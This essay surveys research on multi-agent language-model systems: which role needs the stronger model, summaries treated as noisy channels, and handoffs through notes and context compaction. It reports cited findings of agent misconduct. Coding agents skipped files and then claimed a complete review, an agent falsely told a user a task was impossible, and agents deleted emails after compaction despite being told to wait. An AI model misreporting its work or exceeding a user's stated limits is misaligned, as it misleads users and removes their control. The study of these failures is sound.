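With crossed reports, the first specialist gives its row and the second its column. If they report the top row and the left column, the only label they could share is 1. The planner asks each of them about 1, so it needs at most two checks. With 100 labels in a ten-by-ten grid, identical reports require up to ten checks, while crossed reports still require at most two.

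Each report on its own narrows nine labels to three, so each carries the same amount of information. A planner that evaluated the specialists' reports separately would find no difference between the two designs.

Crossed reports can need more checks on average than identical ones, though. When two identical reports name different rows, the planner knows at once that the labels differ, whereas a row and a column always leave something to check. If the nine labels are equally likely and independent, identical reports need about 0.9 checks on average and crossed reports about 1.3. Crossing is better when the labels often match or when the planner has to limit the number of checks in the worst case.

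### Thinking harder and going back to the source

After reading the reports, a planner can reason about them further or reopen the records behind them. Ao and colleagues separate these options because they solve different problems. Further reasoning can draw out what the reports imply, as it did for the Qwen model with the packed manual, but it can't distinguish between two situations that would have produced the same reports. In the connector example, the planner would receive two reports of 50 per cent whether or not the connectors match, so it has to look at the connectors to find out.

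In a small experiment, language-model agents working only from the reports solved 5 of 8 assignment problems, and reviewing the same reports did not improve the score. Reviewers who could open the full records solved all 8. Eight cases are too few to estimate how much access to the full records helps, but the failures seem to have come from missing information.

Larger tests of programming agents had similar results. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that asking an agent to recheck its finished work brings limited gains for the resources used, while a separate critic that runs new tests can do better. In some runs, the critic tested a case the agent had overlooked and reported a specific failure for the agent to fix.

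A new source helps only if it contains something the agent lacks. In the March experiments by Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.2 per cent of general questions correctly with access to Wikipedia and 90.7 per cent without it. On questions about invented entities, which the model could not have known about, access to a database raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent.

The report must also let the planner find the source again. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that keeps the complete record outside the model's context. For each item, it can show the model the exact text, a summary or a pointer to the original, or leave the item out. Before following a pointer, the system checks that the original is still the same version. A hotel report built this way could give just the price and a pointer to the page.

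The planner would still need a reason to follow that pointer. In Ao and colleagues' model, it has one because it has the probability of every situation that could lie behind a report. A hotel planner with figures on how often hotels add fees could calculate whether opening the page was worthwhile. A real planner rarely has such figures, and one that has never considered fees can't make the calculation.

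### When the reports are wrong

Both theories also assume that reports are accurate. Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities language models state often aren't. In the maze task, exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves for three of four models, including GPT-5, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the probabilities with a small program trained on 100 other mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4-nano came from the fact that the right move in these mazes was down or right 97 per cent of the time. A planner facing a new kind of task can't make such a correction because it has no past cases with known answers.

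Written reports can be wrong about the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In another study it cites, researchers made the agents' tools fail. The agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. In Ao and colleagues' model, a planner can infer a lot from a negative report because the specialist is known to have looked. A real executor that reports "no problems found" may never have opened the file.

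The reader often has no way to tell an observation from a guess. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs by agents that had compacted their records. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. The paper proposes having a model compare each entry with the original record and delete any that the record does not support. This check could catch an invented price but, like Anthropic's citation agent, would probably miss an omission such as the hotel fee.

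## Which role needs the stronger model

A stronger model may write better reports, but it usually costs more per token, so many teams mix models. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the lead agent used the stronger model. Researchers disagree about whether the planner should get the best model. One group found that the choice of model matters more for reading and summarising, while several others found that it matters more for planning.

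### Summaries as a noisy channel

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple team of two models. A small model, the compressor, reads a question and a long document and writes a summary, with instructions not to answer the question. A second and usually larger model, the predictor, answers from the summary alone. The paper treats the compressor as a noisy channel, the information-theory term for a connection that may lose or distort what passes through it.

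To compare compressors without relying on any particular task, they estimate the mutual information between the document and the summary. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so software can calculate how likely it is to write a given summary after reading a given document. The estimate is the average, over many documents and summaries, of

log₂ [ p(z | x) / ((1/N) Σ p(z | xₗ)) ],

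where z is a summary of document x and the sum runs over all N documents in the sample. Each probability also depends on the question.

Suppose there are 20 documents. If a summary is so vague that it could equally well have come from any of them, the ratio is 1 and the summary scores zero. If it could have come from only ten, the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit. If it could have come from only one, the ratio is 20 and the score is about 4.3 bits, which is the maximum for 20 documents however much detail the summary contains.

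The smallest models sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so for most compressors a separate model with 7 or 8 billion parameters calculated the probabilities. Replacing this separate model with another moved all the estimates up or down together but didn't change the trends.

The score reflects how well a summary identifies its document, whereas Chu and Shen's reporting loss measures what is missing about the answer. A report with a hotel's name and advertised price could have come from only one of 20 hotel pages, so it would get the maximum score even if it left out the compulsory fee. In a test on web pages, the score did track how well a model could predict the right answer from the summary (its correlation with perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better, was −0.84). Part of this may be because larger compressors do better on both.

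### A larger compressor or a larger predictor

He and colleagues used five sets of documents:

- LongHealth has invented medical records for 20 patients, each 5,090 to 6,754 words long.
- FinanceBench has company financial reports, which they cut to 21,500 tokens around the answer.
- QASPER has research papers of up to 16,000 tokens.
- WildChat has conversations with a chatbot, which the compressor turned into a memory of the user.
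- FineWeb has web pages of 15,000 to 28,000 tokens.

The compressors were Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The predictors were Llama models with 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 72 billion, and GPT-4o.

On LongHealth, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60 per cent. The larger compressor's summaries were less than a quarter as long and carried 5.5 times as much information per token. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter predictor with a 405-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by at most 12 per cent on LongHealth and 1 per cent on FinanceBench.

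Both replacements made the model about five times larger, but the compressor started at 1.5 billion parameters, where models read medical records poorly, while the predictor started at 70 billion, where they can already find an answer in a short summary. Predictors also improved a lot between 1 billion parameters and 8 to 70 billion. The comparison therefore shows that a very weak compressor does more harm than a good but not excellent predictor. It does not show that the compressor matters more at every size.

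The larger Qwen compressor needed only 1.3 per cent more computation per summary, because it used about 4.7 times as much per token but wrote 4.6 times fewer tokens. This figure is based on the tokens the model writes, so it appears to leave out most of the computation needed to read the document, which rises roughly in proportion to the model's size. The reduction in tokens also depends on the model family, since larger Llama compressors wrote longer summaries on WildChat.

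With compressors of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the team scored 4 percentage points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when it read the full record. On FinanceBench, the team reached 97 per cent of GPT-4o's accuracy.

He et al. found that when the compressors made errors, the summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3 per cent of cases, contained no answer in 33.3 per cent, and left out necessary details in 30.4 per cent. In one case, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The record named the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone, but the summary mentioned only a right frontal tumour, the cervical lymph nodes and "multiple metastases", so no predictor, however large, could have recovered the full list from it.

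### Small agents with an orchestrator that thinks

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its agent team has an orchestrator and three subagents, which search the web, write and run code, and read files. The subagents can't contact each other. They write their results, as a short record of each step, to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads.

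All the agents were Qwen3 models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters for the orchestrator and 1.7, 8 or 32 billion for the subagents. Żywot and colleagues could switch explicit thinking, in which a model reasons in writing before it acts, on or off at each level. They used five benchmarks: GAIA (165 questions that need tools), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME (60 competition maths problems), and samples of 200 questions each from MuSiQue (questions that require linking facts) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

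The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Every agent in the teams has 8 billion parameters.

| | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, no thinking | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| Team, only subagents think | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Team, only orchestrator thinks | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Team, all think | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
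| One 8B agent with tools, thinking | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| One 32B agent with tools, thinking | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

Żywot and colleagues conclude that thinking in the subagents helps little or does harm. The evidence for harm is weak, because when only the subagents thought, scores rose on three benchmarks and fell by a point or less on the other two. The added time is a stronger objection. Thinking added 6.1 seconds per question in the subagents but only 0.6 in the orchestrator, which needed fewer steps when it thought.

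The largest gains are also weak evidence about delegation. With thinking enabled, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME, and its calls on GPQA fell from 72 to 5, so the subagents had almost nothing to do. On MuSiQue, which still needed web searches, enabling thinking helped equally in the orchestrator and the subagents.

On GAIA, the subagents' size made little difference when the orchestrator used thinking mode. With an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, the team scored 23.0 per cent with the smallest and middle-sized subagents and 23.6 per cent with the largest, a difference of one question. Without thinking mode, the score rose with subagent size, from 7.9 per cent to 12.7 and then 13.3.

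The orchestrator's size made no clear difference either. When every agent could think and the subagents had 8 billion parameters, the team scored 24.8 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator and 21.2 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. The study is therefore better evidence for letting the orchestrator think than for giving it a larger model.

### Changing one role at a time

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested model size more directly in *Think Big, Search Small*. Their planner breaks a question into small parts, and an executor searches Wikipedia for each part and returns a short report. The same model always writes the final answer from those reports, so differences in writing can't affect the comparison. They used 3,869 questions from five benchmarks and counted an answer as right only if its wording matched the reference answer.

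Replacing the smallest planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score from 27.9 to 39.2 per cent when paired with the smallest executor, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Upgrading the executors to DeepSeek-V4-Flash as well added only 2.6 points.

A planning error can lead to a wrong answer even when the executor makes no mistakes. In one example, the team had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, a Scottish earl. The DeepSeek planner planned to look up his father and then his father's mother. The small planner planned to look up his mother instead, and the executor correctly found her. The next step was to look up her parents, so the team named the wrong woman even though every search had returned a correct answer.

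Cai and colleagues conclude that planning is the bottleneck. Their scores for other combinations of models make the difference look smaller:

| Planner | With a 1.7B executor | With the planner's model as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2% | 41.8% |

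Enlarging the planner from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters added 4.4 points, and then doing the same for the executor added another 4.3. Nearly half of the total gain from upgrading the planner came from the last step, which replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The small executor's main weakness was that it rarely searched a second time. It did so for only 11 of 6,348 briefs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, did so for 40 per cent. Cai and colleagues trained the small model partly on cases where a second search had been necessary. Under the DeepSeek planner, it then scored 41.8 per cent, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash in that role, and used 37 per cent fewer tokens, which suggests that training can make up for size in a job this narrow.

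In a study of web browsing, too, a larger model helped most in the planner role. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that enlarged the model in one role at a time and fitted success to the logarithm of model size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the agent that clicks and types, and 5.6 for the memory manager. The memory manager is the closest of the three to a summariser, but it mostly retrieves summaries of earlier successful runs, so its low slope doesn't show how large a model needs to be to condense a long document.

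### Whether the findings conflict

The compressors had much more to read than the small subagents. A single FinanceBench excerpt has 21,500 tokens, while in the study by Żywot and colleagues, all the agents together read and wrote an average of 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question. A weak model has fewer chances to overlook something in a few search results than in a long medical record.

The teams also differed in whether the planner could ask again. In the main experiments by He and colleagues, the predictor received one summary and could not request another. The orchestrator in the small-agents study could send a new brief after a bad report, and Cai and colleagues allowed four rounds. He and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which a 405-billion-parameter predictor could question a 3-billion-parameter compressor over three rounds. The second round added information to the summaries,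 but the third did not. This test did not measure whether the answers improved.

Asking again works best when the predictor can see that something is missing. If a summary mentions "multiple metastases" without locating them, the predictor can ask where they were. In another LongHealth case, the record dated a patient's heart disease to 1989, but the summary gave October 1995. A predictor that read only the summary had no reason to doubt that date.

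The result also depends on the kind of answer required. Most of the questions that He and colleagues used were supplied in advance and had an answer in the document, so the predictor had nothing to plan. In a separate test, they gave the predictor the planner's job. It split each of 20 research topics into eight searches, compressors read the results, and the predictor wrote a report, which graders marked on depth, coverage, readability and following instructions. Larger predictors consistently scored higher, and larger compressors also helped. A 14-billion-parameter compressor with GPT-4o as predictor scored 2.3 per cent higher than GPT-4o reading the search results directly, for 28.1 per cent of the OpenAI fees.

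The two studies are therefore compatible. The better model should do the reading when an agent has to find one detail in a long record and has only one chance to report it. When the hard part is deciding what to look up, and each lookup is short, the better model should plan.

A model can be good in one role and poor in another, so overall strength is not the only consideration. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 as planner and executor on five kinds of task. They compared each mixed team with the two single-model teams built from the same models, adjusting for cost. For example, if a mixed team's cost was halfway between those of the single-model teams, they expected its score to be halfway between theirs too.

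On software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above that expectation. With the roles reversed, the same two models scored 8.1 points below it. Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below it. On financial questions, the choice hardly mattered because all four models were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues found that the planner limits the team on some kinds of task and the executor on others.

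Upgrading the planner often costs less than upgrading the executor. The executor reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, and in the median case it costs six times as much as the planner. At that cost ratio, doubling the price of the planner's model raises the total bill by about 14 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the executor's.

### A router that learns the assignment

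A fixed assignment uses the same model in each role for every task, and Cognition found that a weak model may not detect when it needs a stronger one. *GraphPlanner* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a router, a small separate program that chooses a model for each step.

At every step, GraphPlanner chooses a role and a model together, based on the question the team is working on. A planner splits a question into up to three parts, an executor answers one, and a summariser merges the answers. Three roles and the nine models available in training give 27 possible choices. A few rules exclude choices that make no sense, such as starting a run with a summariser or ending it with anything but an executor.

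The router bases its choice on a graph that links questions and responses to the pairs of role and model that handled them, with their past accuracy and cost. A small neural network uses the graph to score how well each pair suits the current question, then turns the scores into probabilities. The router learns by trial and error. It receives

U − αC

for the last step and −αC for every earlier one, where U is the quality of the final answer, C the cost of the step and α the weight given to cost. An early planning step thus earns nothing directly. Training makes it more likely only if it tends to lead to a good enough final answer to justify its cost.

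Feng and colleagues first fixed the workflow and let their router, GraphPlanner, choose only the models. On average over five subject areas, GraphPlanner scored 58.6 per cent in one workflow and 60.4 in another, against 54.8 and 56.2 for the best of five simpler routers, at 40 to 45 per cent lower cost. Because the routers were compared on the same workflow, this is their best evidence that it matters which model is assigned to which role. However, the simpler routers were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to choose one model for a whole question.

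When GraphPlanner could also choose the roles, it averaged 63.6 per cent. The best alternative scored 54.3 per cent with a single model call, while GraphPlanner made an average of 8.1 calls and cost more than four times as much. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, since another router, R2-Reasoner, cost slightly more than GraphPlanner and scored only 50.1 per cent. On common-sense questions, several routers that made a single call did better than GraphPlanner.

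Feng and colleagues do not report how often each model filled each role. They give three examples, but these may be simplified, since the model that writes the final answers is not on their list of available models. For "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", the router uses one executor. For a programming task and a maths problem, it chooses a planner with 8 billion parameters, executors mostly with 7 to 9 billion, and a summariser with 70 billion.

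This is weaker support for giving the summariser the strongest model than it first appears, because the summariser's step in the maths problem is so simple. The problem asks for the price of four notebooks at $3 and three pens at $2. The executors have already worked out 12 and 6, so the summariser only has to write "Total = 12 + 6". That step accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of the run, and a 7-billion-parameter model could almost certainly have done it.

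## Handing over unfinished work through written notes

An agent that stops partway through a task has a harder job than the summariser in that maths problem, because it has to write a note about a task it may not yet understand. If the next agent fails, the first may have found the crucial fact and left it out of the note, or it may never have found it. On a real task, researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know exactly what the first agent had worked out.

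Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used small artificial worlds whose rules are fully listed, so every note can be checked against them. In each world, a chain of eight agents played one after another, passing on a note of at most 300 characters, while a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history.

The design comes from an experiment by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, in which ten chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives per game and left a message for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) later passed texts through chains of 50 language-model agents and found that the texts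 drifted towards similar forms, especially when the instructions were open-ended.

### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each of Liu's worlds is a short text game. The agent reads a screen, replies with one to five actions and reads the next screen. It isn't told the goal. A life ends when the agent runs out of moves, breaks a rule that stops the game or reaches the goal. Five marks on the screen light up as the agent gets closer to the goal, and its score is the number of the highest mark it reaches.

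One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings in a code of off, dim, bright and blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. Four successful completions earn the remaining marks. The agent sees only that the lamps change and that its lives end.

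Every world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and solutions. Each new life uses a different version, so a note that states a rule still helps, but a list of winning moves is almost useless. Object names are invented words, so the agent can't guess the rules from them.

Liu also wrote a designer's note for each world, which states all its rules in at most 300 characters. Liu admitted a world only if a reference model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached the goal in at least eight of ten lives with this note and at most two of ten without it. Of 60 worlds, 56 passed, and in those the model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with the note and 0.6 per cent without it. Low scores therefore mostly reflect missing knowledge, and 300 characters are enough to state the rules.

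Each world has between five and eight rules, 323 in total, and every rule has a multiple-choice question. To grade an agent's note, a separate model answers the questions from the note alone, with "the note does not say" among the options. Each rule then counts as right, wrong or absent. Two grader models agreed on 91.1 per cent of 1,591 answers.

### A chain of eight agents against one

Liu compared six conditions, which differ in what each player receives and what the writer of a note can read:

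| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the note reads |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | – |
| Relay | The previous player's note | That note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | The previous player's note | That note and the records of all lives so far |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | – |
| Memory | Its own full history, as one agent playing all eight lives | – |
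| Oracle | The designer's note | – |

For the four conditions with a series of lives, Liu averaged the scores from the fifth life to the eighth, when the agents had had time to learn. Relay is the ordinary handoff. All six models scored lower in it than a single agent with its full history:

| | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
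| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column divides the gap between Memory and Relay by everything the single agent learned. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is

(4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96) = 0.64 / 2.45 = 26%.

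For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent in its second or third life. The chains were still improving at the end, so handing over through notes slowed learning but didn't stop it.

A model that learns more doesn't necessarily pass on a larger share of what it learned. GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from its own history than GPT-6 Luna did, but it lost 48 per cent of that gain in the chain, while GPT-6 Luna lost 30 per cent.

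### Summaries of summaries

Memory and Relay differ in three ways. In Relay, a new agent takes over after each life, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note builds on the previous note instead of on the full record. The other two chains separate these effects. Writing M, F, C and R for the scores in Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay, the loss is

M − R = (C − R) + (F − C) + (M − F).

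The first bracket is the cost of summarising repeatedly, the next the cost of summarising once, and the last the cost of changing the agent. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, M was 4.24, F 4.29, C 3.47 and R 1.65, so

2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 − 0.05.

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss when the new agent had the complete record. Fitting that record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and repeatedly building on earlier notes lowered it by a further 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss.

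For GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding share on its own ten worst worlds was 82 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because Astra's fresh agents did better with the record than its single agent. Measured against those fresh agents, letting the writer read the record recovered about 60 per cent of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 per cent of its loss. It was also worse at summarising a full record, so it lost slightly more from a single compression than from the repeated ones.

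Liu chose these worlds because they had the largest losses, and some of those losses may have been large partly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, giving the writer the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16. That recovers 61 per cent of the loss, which is probably the fairer figure.

The notation makes it easier to see why the record helps. Let hᵢ be the record of life i and nᵢ the note written after it. In Relay, the writer after life 5 works from

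n₄ and h₅,

while in Compaction relay it works from

n₄ and h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅.

Suppose that in the world with the dials, the second agent sets them to 1 and 2 while the lamps are dim and bright, presses the second button, and the game stops. The agent can't tell whether the settings were wrong, it was too slow or it had skipped a move. Its note may contain only a guess, such as "the second button is dangerous". In the fifth life, another agent fails with different settings. Comparing the two failures might reveal what the lamps mean, but the fifth agent never receives h₂, the record that contains the settings from the second life.

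The graded notes fit this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes in the ordinary chain stated 30 per cent of the rules correctly after the first life and 50 per cent by the fifth, then stopped improving. When a note had a rule right, the next note kept it 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. If those rates stayed constant, the share x of correct rules would settle where losses and gains balance:

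0.11x = 0.14(1 − x), so x = 0.56.

That is close to the 50 per cent Liu observed. The agents copied conclusions well but rarely reached new ones. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the largest losses, the later notes stated 24 per cent of the rules correctly in the ordinary chain and 47 per cent when the writer had the record. Rules missing from one note appeared in the next 8 per cent of the time in the ordinary chain and 16 per cent of the time when the writer had the record.

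According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), deployed agents carry their compacted context forward, so each later summary builds on an earlier one. To counter this weakness, Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

Liu describes this as using storage rather than context, but the writer still has to read the record. If eight lives are equally long, the eight writers together read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 lives' worth of records, compared with 8 in the ordinary chain. On a long task, the record will eventually exceed the writer's context window. Saving it to a file may not be enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested a method that wrote an agent's full context to a file before each compaction, and it did not consistently beat the agent's ordinary summaries. Unlike Liu's writers,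 who always had the record in context, an agent with a file has to decide to open it.

### Longer notes and better instructions

Liu tried changing the request to the writer in the ordinary chain, using GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds:

| Request to the writer | Length limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the note you inherited | 300 characters | 1.98 | 1.65 |
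| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 characters | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| The same list | 600 characters | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what you verified and record what you can't explain | 1,500 characters | 3.49 | 3.83 |

Asking for a revision helped slightly, but the more elaborate requests made the scores a little worse. An instruction can't give the writer evidence from lives it hasn't seen, though it can change how the writer uses the evidence it has. A list of what is still open could in principle preserve puzzling observations for a later agent, but the writer has to guess which ones will matter and can't fit many into 300 characters.

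Note length made a much larger difference. With the plain request, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, and 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu suggests that longer notes have room for raw observations alongside conclusions.

This qualifies the advice about the record. With a limit of 1,500 characters, writers who could read the full record scored 3.47, no better than with a limit of 300 and slightly worse than the ordinary chain. For this model and these worlds, a few more sentences helped as much as access to the whole history. Real summaries, such as those from Anthropic's subagents, are often longer still, but they have to cover far more than six or so rules. The important factor is probably how much space a note has relative to what it must cover.

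People may also have done better partly because their messages could get longer. In the experiment by Tessler and colleagues, the typical message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. The players could also pass on routes because each game stayed the same, and they had two lives to work things out.

### Why stronger models lose on harder worlds

The chain lost more marks in worlds that took longer to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent reached the goal within two lives in 13 worlds, and the chain lost only 0.03 marks in those. An agent that works everything out in one life can write down the answer. The chain lost 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that the single agent solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 that it solved later or failed to solve.

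The four weaker models had little to lose in the "machine" worlds, such as the one with the dials, because they learned little there. They scored only 1.2 to 1.9 even with their full histories, and their chains lost just 0.2 to 0.7 marks. GPT-6.1 Sol could learn those worlds, but usually only over several lives, and its chain lost 2.23 marks. The weaker models lost most in worlds that were easy for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A better model therefore passes on easy discoveries more reliably, but it also makes discoveries that take several lives, which a chain of short notes tends to lose.

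Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and he or she doesn't claim that losses in real work would be as large. The models come from only two providers. Compaction relay covered all 56 worlds for only one model, and DeepSeek played only 31 of them. The code is not public, so other researchers would have to build their own worlds to check the results.

### Taking over an interrupted programming task

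In real programming work, part of the first agent's progress survives in the files it has changed. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much a written account adds. They had the open model Qwen3.6-27B work on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults. They stopped it at three points: after its first change to the code, after the next test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last point, so there were 181 handoffs.

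A second agent then took over the same half-finished files, with either no record of the earlier work, the first agent's full record, free notes or structured notes. Free notes were a summary in ordinary prose. Structured notes had set fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step. Software filled in some fields from the logs, and the model wrote the rest. Three models served as the second agent.

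The effect on effort was large. The table gives the median number of actions and tool results in the second agent's run:

| Second agent | Files alone | Full record | Free notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

An agent given only the files can read the changed code, but it has to rediscover why the first agent changed it and which tests that agent had run. This repeated work is the "debt" in the paper's title. The record removed 57 to 59 per cent of the steps, and the notes removed 20 to 46 per cent.

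The record made the first prompt about 12 times as long, at 87,000 characters, but total token use fell because the agent took fewer steps and so reread everything fewer times. For Qwen, the median total was 1.63 million tokens with the files alone, 811,000 with the record and about 600,000 with free notes. These totals leave out the tokens used to write the notes. That probably matters little, since reading the record once takes perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and the notes saved about a million.

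The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller:

| Second agent | Files alone | Full record | Free notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The record helped all three models by more than chance would explain. Notes clearly helped only Devstral, and much of that gain came from work that was already finished. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had fixed the fault before the interruption, so the second only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral did so in 47 of these cases with the files alone and in 60 with free notes, which accounts for 13 of the 17 extra successes that free notes brought. Among the 110 handoffs where the fault still needed fixing, successes rose only from 15 to 18.

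Some failures came from details that the notes left out. In one task, which involved a fault in the testing program pytest, Qwen succeeded with the record and with free notes. It failed with structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the first agent's tests had passed. In another task, only the structured notes led to a fix, because they named the relevant test and what was still uncertain. KC and Budathoki also saw agents trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continue with the wrong approach, despite instructions to check it.

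Compaction can also increase an agent's effort without reducing its success rate. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) deleted older parts of agents' contexts during planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks as before (85 per cent against 80), but its calls to look up information rose from 21 to 64. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would not have shown this increase. The same deletions caused no such rise in ALFWorld, a household game where the agent can look around again.

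### A decision lost before the agent acted on it

A decision that an agent has made but not yet turned into code cannot be recovered from the files. In a coding session described in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), a user complained that text copied from a terminal came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent discovered that it could intercept the copied text and clean it, and decided to do so. Before it had written any of the code, its context filled up and the software compacted it. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copying could not be intercepted.

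Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before that point. With compaction switched off, the agent followed its original plan in 15 of 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs after a standard model-written summary, and in 24 of 35 with a method that kept the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word.

The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the standard summariser doesn't receive. The word-for-word method lets the agent search that reasoning later, but even when Woolford and Suzuki removed this ability, the agent kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs. Its earlier remarks and actions apparently gave it enough clues to recognise what it had been doing. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with the word-for-word method without the search ability, and in none of 20 runs after a standard summary. All of those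 summaries described the search as finished and reported that the agent had found no way to intercept the text.

The evidence comes from a single session, which Woolford and Suzuki chose because compaction had gone wrong in it, and they also designed the method that did best. The session does show that a summary can present an open question as settled. This is more harmful than omitting the question, because the next agent has no reason to look into it again.

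### How often a user's instructions survive

A user's standing instructions may also exist only in the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the context reached 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and the agent continued after a neutral message such as "Keep going." The agent never deleted emails before the summary, but it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

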